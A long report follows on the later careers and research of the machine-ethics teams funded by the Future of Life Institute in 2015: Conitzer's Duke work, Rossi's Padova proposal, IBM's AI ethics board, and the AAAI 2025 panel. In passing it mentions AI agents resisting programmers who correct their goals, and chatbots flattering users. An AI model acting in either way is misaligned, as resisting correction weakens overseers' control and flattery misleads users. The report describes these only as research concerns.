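# What the machine ethics researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute in 2015 did next

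## The 2015 grants, the two teams and their first results

Machine ethics is research on building moral judgement or moral constraints into artificial systems. Typical problems are how a self-driving car should choose when every manoeuvre will hurt somebody, and how a program that matches kidney donors with patients should rank the patients. Alignment research is research on making AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue what people intend or value. It arose more from a worry about control than from moral dilemmas. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* gives a prominent place to the danger of losing control over advanced agents, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

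The two fields overlap because both face the problem of getting human values into a machine, but one can succeed where the other fails. A program could judge correctly who should get a kidney and still resist its programmers when they try to correct it. A perfectly obedient system will do harm if its operator wants it to.

In 2015, two of the grants made by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit based in Boston, went to teams in machine ethics. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, led one, with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg among his colleagues. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, led the other. These four went on to do very different things over the next eleven years, and it is an open question how much of their work stayed connected to alignment research.

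### Why one funder paid for both

The money came out of a conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk afterwards promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute called for proposals. Musk's gift could supply $6 million for this round. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which followed the selection closely, judged that there were more good proposals than that sum would cover and added $1,186,000, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. On 1 July the institute's president announced the result: Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, named 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, that would share about $7 million over three years. (The exact total is uncertain. The institute's annual report for 2015 gives $7.1 million, the awards in that report's own table add up to about $6.7 million, and Future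 of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page, has $6.5 million.)

The call asked for work that would make AI "robust and beneficial", a criterion broad enough to include both a philosopher who studies promising and a logician. Open Philanthropy's staff welcomed this breadth. They thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which directions would matter once AI systems became dangerous, so they hoped for experts from many backgrounds. They also saw the round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and a chance to build a field. Machine ethics researchers included prominent academics such as Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, who praised the programme's mix of disciplines in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Machine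 ethics and AI safety researchers had also begun to share venues. The contents list of *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), has papers on ethical robots next to papers on how an artificial agent might select its values or corrupt its own reward.

The award table in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists grants for alignment and preference learning of $342,727 to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, $250,000 to Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford and $50,000 to Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Other grants related to ethics went to Daniel Weld ($200,000 for ethical limits on planning algorithms), Wendell Wallach ($180,000 for workshops on controlling autonomous machines), Michael Wooldridge ($125,000 for a code of ethics for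 AI research), Peter Asaro ($116,974 for work on liability and policy), Adrian Weller ($50,000 for AI agents that police other agents) and Kaj Sotala ($20,000 for teaching machines human moral concepts). Duke was to receive $200,000 and Padova $275,000, the second largest of the 32 project grants, after Russell's.

The alignment grants and the machine ethics grants proposed very different methods, according to their project summaries. Fallenstein planned toy models of a "corrigible" agent, which lacks the usual incentive to resist its programmers when they fix errors in its goals, a problem that needs no theory of right and wrong. Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour without the standard assumption that they choose optimally, since procrastinating, for example, does not show that someone values delay. Christiano proposed to shape a system's behaviour by what a human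 operator would have done if involved in the decision. The Duke team planned to ask people directly for moral judgments, and the Padova team planned to write many of the principles as rules. Open Philanthropy named Russell, Evans and Christiano when it listed approaches to learning what humans value. The list was open-ended, so the absence of Conitzer and Rossi is only weak evidence that the safety-minded funder associated value learning with other projects.

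### What each team promised

Conitzer's team objected that most existing AI systems choose by consequences alone, while people also care about rights, roles, promises, motives and intentions. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar 2016) reproduces the team's plan, which had two stages. The team would first identify the morally relevant features of a situation by reading moral philosophy, surveying people and using machine learning to find the factors that affect their judgements. It would then use game theory and social choice to make these features precise, weigh them when they conflict, and build them into a system. Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision, for example by voting. The team hoped that the work would eventually help "highly advanced AI systems" to act ethically. It also hoped that people could compare their own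 judgements with the machine's and notice errors caused by partiality or inattention.

In the Padova proposal, Rossi expected people and machines to make many decisions together, in driving, health care and assistive technology, and she wanted those decisions to respect safety constraints and ethical principles as well as everyone's preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, basic ethical "laws" would become constraints on action. Further prioritized, context-dependent constraints would cover the rest of ordinary morality, and a conflict-resolution engine would settle clashes between them. The team also intended to have machines learn ethical principles and predict violations.

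Conitzer at Duke was formally the sole primary investigator on the first grant, and Rossi at Padova on the second. Duke's Bass Connections teaching programme lists the first award under both Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong in *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Schaich Borg is not listed there, but she is connected to the grant through the team's 2017 paper, which she wrote with Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong, Yuan Deng and Max Kramer, and which acknowledges the institute's funding.

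For Padova the record is fuller. Rossi, in *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, a set of slides on the project, names four research partners besides herself:

- Joshua Greene of Harvard, who studies the psychology and neuroscience of moral judgement
- John Tasioulas of King's College London, a philosopher of ethics and human rights
- K. Brent Venable of Tulane University and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, who works on preferences and constraints
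- Brian Williams of MIT, who works on robotics and on scheduling under uncertainty

The project also took on Andrea Loreggia as a postdoctoral researcher at Padova, doctoral students in law and psychology, and three undergraduates at Tulane. Rossi was the only one of the five principals at Padova, and by 2016 she listed IBM as a second affiliation.

### Duke: predicting judgements and solving moral games

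The Duke team had its first result a year into the grant. It took an existing set of moral ratings, which some of its members had helped to collect, and tried to predict how a given person would rate a given case on a scale from 1 to 5. It used recommender systems, the kind of algorithm that predicts how much someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. Kumar reports that the best of them was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

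That is a real but modest signal. Ratings of moral wrongness tend to cluster, so a program that always gave the most common rating might well beat the 20% expected from random guessing too. Kumar gives no figure for that simpler strategy. The team also wanted to know whether the features the algorithm had constructed amounted to principles behind people's judgements, and in September 2016 it was still trying to interpret them.

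A survey in the same period asked people whether they would rather have a computer or a human make morally loaded decisions, from guiding military drones to assigning donated kidneys. People preferred the computer mainly when they believed that computers can handle complex tasks, and worries about fairness or harm mattered less than expected. Most participants preferred the computer for familiar jobs such as setting a car's following distance or calculating an insurance premium. The team suspected that mere exposure to the idea of a computer deciding partly explained this preference. These findings were interim, and the team had planned but not yet run an experiment to vary exposure deliberately.

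*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) sets out the ideas behind this work. Conitzer and his colleagues observe that AI research has gained a great deal from general theories. A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty, for example, is useful in every application that involves such planning. Moral decisions have no comparable theory, and the alternative is to write many special rules for each domain. They consider two approaches to this problem, game theory and machine learning.

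Their main example for game theory is the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and gives player 2 some amount *x*, which the experimenter triples. Player 2 receives 3*x* and may return any amount *y*. Player 1 ends with 100 − *x* + *y* and player 2 with 3*x* − *y*. If both care only about their own money, player 2 returns nothing, however much he receives, and player 1 foresees this and gives nothing. Real people give money in both roles. For instance, if *x* = 50 and *y* = 75, player 1 finishes with $125 and player 2 with $75. If both act selfishly, player 1 finishes with $100 and player 2 with nothing.

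Conitzer and colleagues think that the theory can't be repaired by making the players altruistic, that is, by adding some concern for the other's payoff to each player's utility and solving the game as before. Player 2 does wrong by keeping everything because player 1 trusted him, and whether he has betrayed her depends on what she could have had without trusting him. One must already have solved the game to know that, so the moral assessment and the solution have to proceed together.

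A procedure that Conitzer had published with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008 does this by alternating between them. It first solves the selfish game, in which player 1 gets $100 and player 2 gets nothing. It then changes player 2's preferences so that he wants player 1 to end up with at least $100, unless this would leave him with less than he got before. If she now gives him $50, he holds $150. He returns $50, because this brings her back to $100 and still leaves him with $100. She therefore no longer loses money by trusting him. The procedure then solves the changed game and adjusts the preferences again.

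The 2008 procedure is elegant, but it covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened. A deeper limit comes from how game theory describes a situation. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it, in which case it will kill another. Many people see a large moral difference between letting the first die and killing the second, but the game tree is symmetric, so no solution method based only on the tree can tell the options apart. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at every decision point as the "passive" one. Facts from outside the game, such as a player's earlier crimes, would need further additions, and enough of these might turn the representation into the collection of special rules that they wanted to avoid.

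The machine learning approach is more direct. Researchers describe each dilemma as a list of features, collect people's judgements about which actions are right, and train a classifier to predict the judgements from the features. For a car about to crash, the features might be the expected deaths under each option and who was at fault. For allocating a kidney, they might be the chance of rejection and the urgency of the patient's need. The team examined the kidney case in a separate study in 2018. A general system needs more abstract features that apply across domains, and the team suggests drawing these from psychologists' lists of moral foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The two approaches can also be combined by giving the classifier the verdict of a moral game-theoretic analysis as another feature.

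People disagree about morality, though, so a designer has to decide whose judgements the system should learn. Conitzer and colleagues leave two options open. The designer could adopt the values of one person or group, or could model many people's values and combine them by social choice, for example by letting the models vote on the available actions or by keeping only the values that everyone shares. They discuss this in less than a paragraph, and it isn't the paper's main subject, but it is the part of the paper closest to later work on collective choice in alignment.

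The paper also responds to the objection that a machine that learns morality from people will never be better than people. It argues that combining many people's judgements can cancel out individual errors, so the result may be better than anyone's own judgement, and that the learning algorithm might uncover principles nobody had noticed. But combining judgements does not correct errors that nearly everyone shares, and the paper does not solve this problem. Conitzer had raised it in an interview that Kumar quotes, saying that the same tests a hundred years ago would have produced far more racist and sexist answers, and that present attitudes, to animals for example, may look no better in another hundred years.

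### Padova: ethical principles in group decisions

Rossi's team had published its own framework a year earlier, in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports no experiment, and its value lies in how it poses the problem. It won an AAAI Blue Sky award (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*).

The paper first considers which ethics to build in, and finds problems with each of the three main traditions. Rules about duties are easy to implement but rigid. Maximising good consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue requires long training towards a standard that nobody can state. All three also face a common obstacle. The rule "don't lie", for example, doesn't specify machine movements, so a machine that follows it must recognise which acts of communication count as lying, and that seems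 to require something close to general intelligence. In 2016, this was a reason to think full machine ethics was far off.

As a stopgap, they look to the human brain. When people consider pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, they have an emotional response against it and a calculating one in favor. Greene had gathered evidence linking these responses to different brain structures, with a third that seems to weigh the two. An artificial system might copy this arrangement, starting with simple rules and limited cost-benefit estimates, then learning when to trust which. They also draw on Aristotle's point that any code of law will sometimes give a perverse result or no answer, so a good judge needs equity, the capacity to correct the result or fill the gap. They leave the question of how to program equity for later.

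The technical proposal builds on earlier AI research on constraints and preferences. A plan must satisfy every hard constraint, but it can satisfy a soft constraint to varying degrees, so soft constraints can express preferences or principles that sufficiently good results may override. Where comparisons are more natural than degrees, the team uses CP-nets, a compact notation for conditional preferences such as "on a country road, driving slowly is better than driving fast". Because the world is uncertain, no plan is certain to never break an ethical law. The team therefore proposes chance constraints, under which a plan is acceptable only if the probability of a violation stays below a fixed bound.

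The most original part of the paper concerns whether ethical principles should enter a group decision as if they were the preferences of one more voter. Suppose five passengers in a shared car vote on a route, and four of them favour one that breaks a safety rule. If the rule counts as a sixth ballot, it loses four to two. If it acts as a hard constraint, that route is excluded before the vote. The hard constraint looks better here, but many values come in degrees and do not divide the options neatly into allowed and forbidden. Greene and colleagues wanted to replace ordinary preference aggregation with what they called value, ethics and preference fusion, which would combine all three without letting preferences override principles, but they did not define how it would work.

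They explained more clearly why standard voting theory would not supply it. Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, but a group of machines and people may have few voters and an enormous number of options, because each option is a combination of features. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to rank one by one. Preferences over one feature often depend on another, and some will be missing or imprecise. Any workable method has to use the structure of the options and run in reasonable time. Rossi's slides also include a plan to treat morality as a distance between preference orderings, so that a system could measure how far someone's preferences are from what ethics recommends.

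The two teams knew each other's work. Conitzer and colleagues cite the Padova papers as related but distinct. The Duke team meant to use social choice to combine different people's moral views, while the Padova team meant to use it to reconcile people's preferences with a moral ranking independent of those preferences.

### Early contact, and four signs of it

Both teams met alignment researchers while the grants ran. In the early summer of 2016, MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium series in Berkeley on robust and beneficial AI. Rossi took part and gave a talk called "Moral Preferences". Conitzer's team presented its project at AAAI's ethics workshop and joined a panel there on research directions for keeping AI beneficial. In October 2016 Sinnott-Armstrong led a public discussion funded by the Future of Life Institute. *Walter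 Sinnott-Armstrong discusses artificial intelligence and morality* (Er, 2016) reports that the topics ranged from self-driving cars to programming AI so that it would not eliminate the human race. The team's own research did not cover preventing human extinction, and Conitzer was telling interviewers at the time that rogue AI was not a present threat.

All of this is weak evidence of contact with alignment research. The two framework papers had ten authors, none of them from an alignment organisation, and a talk at a colloquium does not commit anyone to anything. The later careers need a more definite test, so this report counts a researcher as having contact with alignment research if there is a tie through at least one of the problem studied, the co-authors, the funders, or use of the work by alignment researchers.

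Funding is probably the weakest sign of contact with alignment research, since all 37 teams of 2015 had it, including the economist who studied tax policy for an automated economy. Funders can also give money to people they already know. Rossi sat on the institute's scientific advisory board while she held its grant, according to Conn (2015), in *From the WP*. Open Philanthropy's staff came to share a version of this doubt. In their *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), they wrote that they had grown more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. They named no projects. Both teams here built on tools they already had, Conitzer on his solution concept of 2008 and Rossi on more than a decade of work on constraints and preferences. But most researchers apply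 for grants with the methods they know, and using those methods on moral questions was a real change of subject.

The problem a paper studies is better evidence of a link to alignment research than the vocabulary it uses. In her 2015 summary, Rossi already wanted machines to have values "always aligned to humans'", but she meant something much closer to ordinary good conduct than to Fallenstein's corrigible superintelligence. Co-authorship shows that two groups worked together, but not that the alignment researchers shaped the question. Use of the work by alignment researchers is the sign least likely to arise by accident, though a citation may be only a courtesy.

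The four signs, even together, cannot establish that the work made any AI system safer, or what these researchers would have done without the tie. A missing sign is also weak evidence that the work was irrelevant, since a result can go unused for years before someone needs it. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, it acknowledged that it was hoping for benefits from the long-term development of a field and did not expect to be able to say with confidence how far the projects were succeeding.

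## Rossi at IBM and in AI governance, 2015 to 2026

Francesca Rossi joined IBM in 2015, the year the Future of Life Institute chose her project, and her posts since then have mainly concerned how companies and governments should manage AI. Her Padova team had planned to write ethical principles into machines, but at IBM she has worked largely on rules for the people who build and sell them. Baram (2021) reports in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* that she dislikes the phrase "ethical A.I." because she thinks ethics belongs to the whole ecosystem around a technology, from researchers to consumers, and not to the technology itself. She also kept publishing technical papers on ethical limits for machines.

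### From Padova to IBM

Rossi moved from Padova to IBM gradually. In April 2016, *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2016) still introduced her as a Padova researcher, and she wrote in it that she had worked in academia ever since her doctorate. A later biography, the Computer History Museum's *Francesca Rossi*, describes her as a distinguished research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center and a Padova professor on leave. The Future of Life Institute's grants were to run for three years, so most of the Padova project fell after Rossi, its leader, had joined IBM.

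Rossi's mandate at IBM was AI ethics, and she began by convening 40 colleagues to explore the subject (Green and Lim, 2021, *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*). The group wrote a paper called *Learning to Trust AI Systems*, in which IBM committed to an internal ethics board, ethics training for the whole company, a research programme, participation in outside initiatives on AI ethics, and regular meetings with academics, policymakers and non-governmental organisations (Ganapini, 2021, *Responsible Use of Technology*). The research programme was to study AI systems "aligned with the organization's values", which is a different aim from that of alignment researchers. They worry about highly capable systems that pursue goals nobody chose, whereas a product can satisfy a company's values if the company is willing to put its name on it.

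IBM's researchers also built open-source tools. One of them, AI Fairness 360, has 70 measures of fairness and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. The Ad Council, an American advertising non-profit, used it to look for unwanted bias in television and online advertising. Other tools help developers explain a model's outputs or defend the model against inputs designed to fool it. These problems are real and engineers can measure progress on them, but they all arise with systems far weaker than the ones alignment researchers fear.

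### Committees outside the company

Rossi represented IBM in the Partnership on AI, which IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind) founded in 2016 to study and share good practice. In her 2016 slides, Rossi said that half of the board would come from outside the companies and that the Partnership would not regulate, lobby or govern. She invited anyone interested to talk to her "or Yann, or Mustafa, or Demis", presumably Yann LeCun of Facebook and Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. She therefore had easy access to people who ran leading AI laboratories, but the Partnership could only advise their companies. Rossi later sat on its board of directors as IBM's representative, according to The Org's *Francesca Rossi*.

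She also joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that the Commission set up in 2018. The group wrote guidelines on trustworthy AI the following year. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk. IBM has supported this risk-based approach. Rossi's position was ambiguous, since she was advising a regulator while working for a company that its rules would cover. But technical expertise on AI is concentrated in companies, and a panel without company researchers might have written rules that nobody could apply.

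Her other posts were in the research community. AAAI's *Francesca Rossi* lists her on the steering committee of the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery have run the conference since 2018, giving machine ethics researchers a regular venue of their own. She has also edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Her 2016 slides announce the journal's new track on AI and society, which would take short opinion pieces as well as scientific papers and had a section on the long-term effects of AI.

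AAAI's members then chose her as president. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) dates the start of her presidency to 2022, and she was the outgoing president in March 2025.

### How IBM's ethics board works

IBM says its AI ethics board received its mandate in 2019, but Reuters gave the year as 2018 in an investigation that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Rossi has co-chaired the board from the start, at first with Christina Montgomery, who was IBM's chief privacy officer at the time. In 2021 it had about 20 members, all department leaders. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) names members responsible for workplace culture, social responsibility, sustainability, public policy and software products, as well as Kush Varshney from the research division. Everyone named in the review worked for IBM. A Policy Advisory Committee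 of the company's most senior leaders oversees the board and helps decide how much risk IBM will accept.

Most projects never reach the board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who examine proposed uses first and handle low-risk cases themselves. Reed explains in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* that for a riskier case, the company completes a formal assessment and sends it to the board. There is also a list of uses that always need the board's approval.

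Suppose a unit wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The focal point would ask what data the developers used, who would operate the software and where, whether it could violate anyone's rights, and whether it complied with privacy law. Another standard question is whether a client could use the product for a harmful secondary purpose, such as deciding which employees to fire. The focal point would also check what the board had decided about similar products and whether this one met IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy.

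The board can refuse a project, but IBM says it usually sets "guardrails", meaning conditions on how the project may go ahead. Montgomery and Rossi wrote in a 2023 account published through IBM that the board's remit covers research, products, services and internal policies. The system's main advantage is its reach, since 20 executives could not inspect everything that a company with more than 345,000 employees does. Because the board relies on the focal points for that reach, they are also the system's weakest part. They work in the units whose projects they assess, and if one wrongly classes a project as low-risk, the board may never hear of it.

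It is hard to say how often the board has changed anything. The five-year review gives the number of technology suppliers IBM had trained in ethics (more than 600 by the end of 2023), but not the number of projects the board had rejected or altered, or whether the senior committee had ever overruled the board.

IBM has since renamed the board the Responsible Technology Board and extended its scope to other emerging technologies such as quantum computing. Montgomery has left her post, and Betsy Greytok now co-chairs the board with Rossi. On IBM's page about its approach, the two compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison fits because the board exists to let IBM sell AI with confidence, and refusing a project serves that purpose.

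### A refusal and a disputed contract

The board's one well-documented refusal came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to adapt its facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined because people could do the checks by hand, which would intrude less on privacy and leave no photographs in an AI database. Her account shows that the board can turn away a paying client, but she is the board's co-chair, the client is anonymous, and the value of the work is unknown. Within months IBM was leaving the market for general facial recognition anyway, so the refusal may have cost it little.

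Google offers a better example of an internal committee refusing money. Euronews reports that Google's cloud division was keen to sell AI that assesses borrowers and expected large revenues from it. In October 2020, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against a client's lending project because a system that learned from past loans might repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all similar deals until researchers made progress on the problem.

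IBM's promise on facial recognition became controversial in 2023, when the company signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a national biometrics platform. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had written to Congress in June 2020 that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the platform would first match fingerprints, then match faces for immigration officials, and finally match faces for the police. It would compare one person's photograph with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had called this "one-to-many" matching the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

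An IBM spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitments. He said the platform helps officials identify suspects by checking stored fingerprints and photographs, and that it cannot take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law.

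IBM's distinction is real, because a system that can't process video is much less useful for watching a street. But the defence depends on a narrow reading of "general purpose", and IBM alone decided what its promise meant. Wilding does not report whether the ethics board reviewed the contract.

Critics of company self-governance had predicted this kind of trouble. Rights activists told Reuters in 2021 that internal committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits how much they can disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought transparent and independent committees might be better than any other solution, but unrealistic, so he preferred external oversight. Bill Foster, a US congressman, said that a company that gives up profit for a social goal has to answer to its shareholders while its competitors carry on. Even Ganapini, who disclosed working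 with Rossi's research team at the time, argued that companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight and clear laws.

IBM, Google and Microsoft answered that they would welcome clear regulation as long as it was flexible, and that responsible behaviour was in their financial interest. Rossi made a similar argument to Baram, saying that the company should not do something legal if it would damage clients' trust. This argument is persuasive where clients can see the harm and take their business elsewhere, but weaker where the client wants the intrusive system and the harm falls on other people, as critics feared in the Home Office case.

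The company's support for regulation also has limits. IBM wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead of algorithms, and to hold those who create and deploy AI accountable. It opposes requiring developers to get a government license, and it argues that openly available models are safer. Montgomery presented its case for "precision regulation" to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Rules about uses work well for hiring or lending software but do less about a general-purpose model that might be dangerous before anyone chooses a use for it, which is the case that most concerns alignment researchers.

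### The AAAI panel on the future of AI research

Rossi dealt most directly with questions about highly capable AI at the end of her AAAI presidency, when she led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also surveyed 475 people, 67% from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Each chapter of the resulting report, AAAI (2025), presents the panel's main takeaway and, in a separate part, the respondents' views, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Ethics and safety share one chapter, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, has its own.

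The survey's best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, although headlines presented it as being about language models. Only 19% of respondents worked in companies, so people who train the largest models can have been only a small part of the sample. The answers may therefore have been less influenced by commercial hype, but also less informed about what the newest systems could do.

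The result affects how urgent alignment research looks. If current methods lead to AGI, researchers must learn to control systems much like today's, and perhaps soon. If AGI needs some new idea, they may have more time, but techniques developed for today's models may not work on later ones. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because a system could be dangerous in one domain, such as computer hacking, long before it matched people in everything.

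Designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was the research priority for 77% of respondents, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The majority favored some kind of caution, but they could have disagreed completely about which risks are acceptable. Their answers also don't show whether they expected advanced systems to resist human control, or what research they thought would prevent it.

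AI progress since March 2025 has made the scaling result look overstated. Systems built on the same basic methods have improved quickly at mathematics, programming and long unsupervised tasks, and anyone who took the 76% to mean that current approaches were nearly exhausted was wrong. Whether scaling up can produce AGI is still an open question, because researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and whether any system has reached it. The recent gains have also come from new training methods and the software around the models as well as from greater scale, so a sceptic could fairly say that they took more than "scaling up". The 77% result is a judgement about priorities, so faster progress can't refute it, and arguably makes choosing an acceptable level of risk more urgent.

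The panel's work continued after Rossi's presidency. Panel members began a series of video discussions on selected chapters, and in December 2025 AIhub published the first, on AGI, in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

### Rossi's position in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Rossi was an IBM Fellow and the company's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, according to her SNF Nostos conference biography, *Francesca Rossi*. She worked at the Watson laboratory in New York, still co-chaired the renamed board, and was teaching a course on AI ethics at Columbia University.

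In IBM's interview *The ethicist's rule*, Rossi said her main rule is that an AI system can never be accountable for what it produces, however much of the work it did. She uses chatbots daily to prepare lectures and look for research directions, but opens every reference they suggest to check that the paper exists and supports the claim. She also thinks it is a category mistake to ask an AI to settle a question of values, because such questions depend on lived experience, having a body and living among other people.

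This is more cautious than the 2015 Padova proposal, in which machines were to learn ethical principles and take part in decisions with people. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can respect limits set by people without having the authority to set them itself, but the Padova proposal left much more of the moral reasoning to the machine.

Rossi doubts that any review before release can certify a model as completely safe, because a malicious user could misuse any language model. She thinks the danger is smaller for the models that IBM builds for businesses, because they have specific tasks and IBM can train the users. That reasoning applies to software that IBM supplies to a client, but less well to its Granite models, which it has released as open source since May 2024, because IBM can't train everyone who downloads them.

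She also worries that people now deploy AI agents, which can act as well as chat, faster than anyone can govern them, and that chatbots flatter their users. When her cat needed surgery, a chatbot told her to come back the next day with news, although "of course it doesn't care about my cat". Flattery also concerns alignment researchers, who treat it as an example of a model learning to please people instead of serving their interests. Rossi worries mostly about its effect on users, who may lose the habit of having their ideas challenged.

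### Ties to alignment research

The tie is partial when judged by the problem studied. IBM's five principles of 2021 were explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. By July 2026 the fairness principle had become "Fairness and Human Value Alignment", and IBM gave as examples that a system should not generate hateful content or carry out harmful actions. IBM therefore uses the language of alignment for something close to good conduct in a product. The robustness principle now includes coping with unpredictable behaviour by other AI systems, which is closer to a question safety researchers ask about agents. Rossi's biographies list value alignment among her research interests, but her governance work has mostly dealt with harms from systems that remain under their owners' control.

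Co-authorship links Rossi more clearly to Stuart Russell, whose alignment research at Berkeley had also received one of the 2015 grants. TechSpot notes that Russell contributed to the AAAI report, and he criticised the vast investments in scaling when it came out. However, contributing to a survey of 17 topics does not amount to a research collaboration with Rossi, and the two had already known the same institutions for a decade.

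Rossi's 2015 collaborator John Tasioulas moved from King's College London to Oxford, where he became the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI. Vincent Conitzer, who had led the Duke team, also took a post there, as head of technical AI engagement, according to the author notes in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). Much of the institute's interest is in law and human rights, Tasioulas's field. For instance, its *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (October 2026) discussed a resolution on AI that the UN Human Rights Council had adopted on 6 October. The institute connects the two 2015 machine ethics teams with each other more than it connects Rossi's work with alignment research.

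IBM has employed Rossi since 2015 and pays for her board's work as part of its business. Besides her seat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, she has held one at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to CERN's *Rossi, Francesca*. Those seats show that people concerned with the long-term future of AI wanted her advice, but they are not grants for alignment research.

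Alignment researchers have made limited use of the AAAI survey. Teun van der Weij shared its figures on scaling and risk on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, and said he had not seen the report posted anywhere (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

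## Rossi's research on ethical limits and two-speed reasoning, 2018 to 2026

While setting up IBM's ethics board, Rossi continued the technical work of the Padova grant. Andrea Loreggia, the project's postdoctoral researcher, and K. Brent Venable, one of its principals, kept working with her, and Nicholas Mattei, first at IBM and later at Tulane University, joined them. They first studied how a machine can serve people's preferences without letting those preferences override ethical principles, a problem Greene and colleagues had left open in 2016. From 2020 the group spent more of its time on the broader question of when a machine should trust a quick answer and when it should stop to reason.

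### Measuring how far preferences are from ethics

The group's first tool was the CP-net, the notation for conditional preferences from the 2016 paper. It is a graph of the features of a decision, with an arrow from one feature to another when the preference about the second depends on the first. Each preference holds when everything else is equal.

Suppose a delivery driver can take a street past a school or the ring road, and can drive fast or slowly. She prefers the school street because it is shorter, and she prefers to drive fast on either route. Her CP-net ranks "school street, fast" first and "ring road, slow" last. It does not rank the other two options against each other, because she hasn't said whether the shorter route matters more to her than speed. An ethical CP-net for the same choice might rank the ring road above the school street, with slow driving better near the school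 and fast driving better on the ring road, where a slow van is a hazard. This ranks all four options, from best to worst: ring road fast, ring road slow, school street slow, school street fast.

Four options make six pairs. The two CP-nets order four of the pairs in opposite ways and agree on one, and the driver's CP-net does not rank the sixth. The number of reversed pairs, four here, is a simple measure of distance. A second driver who also loves speed but prefers the ring road would reverse only one.

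*CPMetric* (2018) explains that CP-nets should be compared by the distance between their rankings, because two CP-nets with similar statements can rank the options very differently. But a ranking can be exponentially larger than the CP-net that generates it, so an exact comparison is often impractical. Loreggia and his colleagues therefore used an approximation that is quick to compute, and *CPMetric* trains a neural network to estimate the distance.

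In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe how a machine could use this distance. They call a system "ethically bounded" if it may find its own way to a goal, but only within limits set by ethical principles. If a person's CP-net is close enough to the ethical one, the machine follows the person's preferences. Otherwise it goes down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold. For the first driver, the machine would reject driving fast past the school. Driving fast on the ring road is one of the two options that come next in her ranking and is also the ethically best, so the machine could choose it while departing only slightly from her preferences.

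The method is attractive because it interferes only when preferences and ethics diverge. However, a CP-net records order, not degree, so a plain count treats every reversed pair alike, whether a minute's delay or a child's life is at stake. A small distance can also hide a terrible first choice, because two rankings of a million options may agree almost everywhere and differ only at the top, which is the part the machine acts on. The second threshold doesn't catch this, since it applies only to people who have failed the first.

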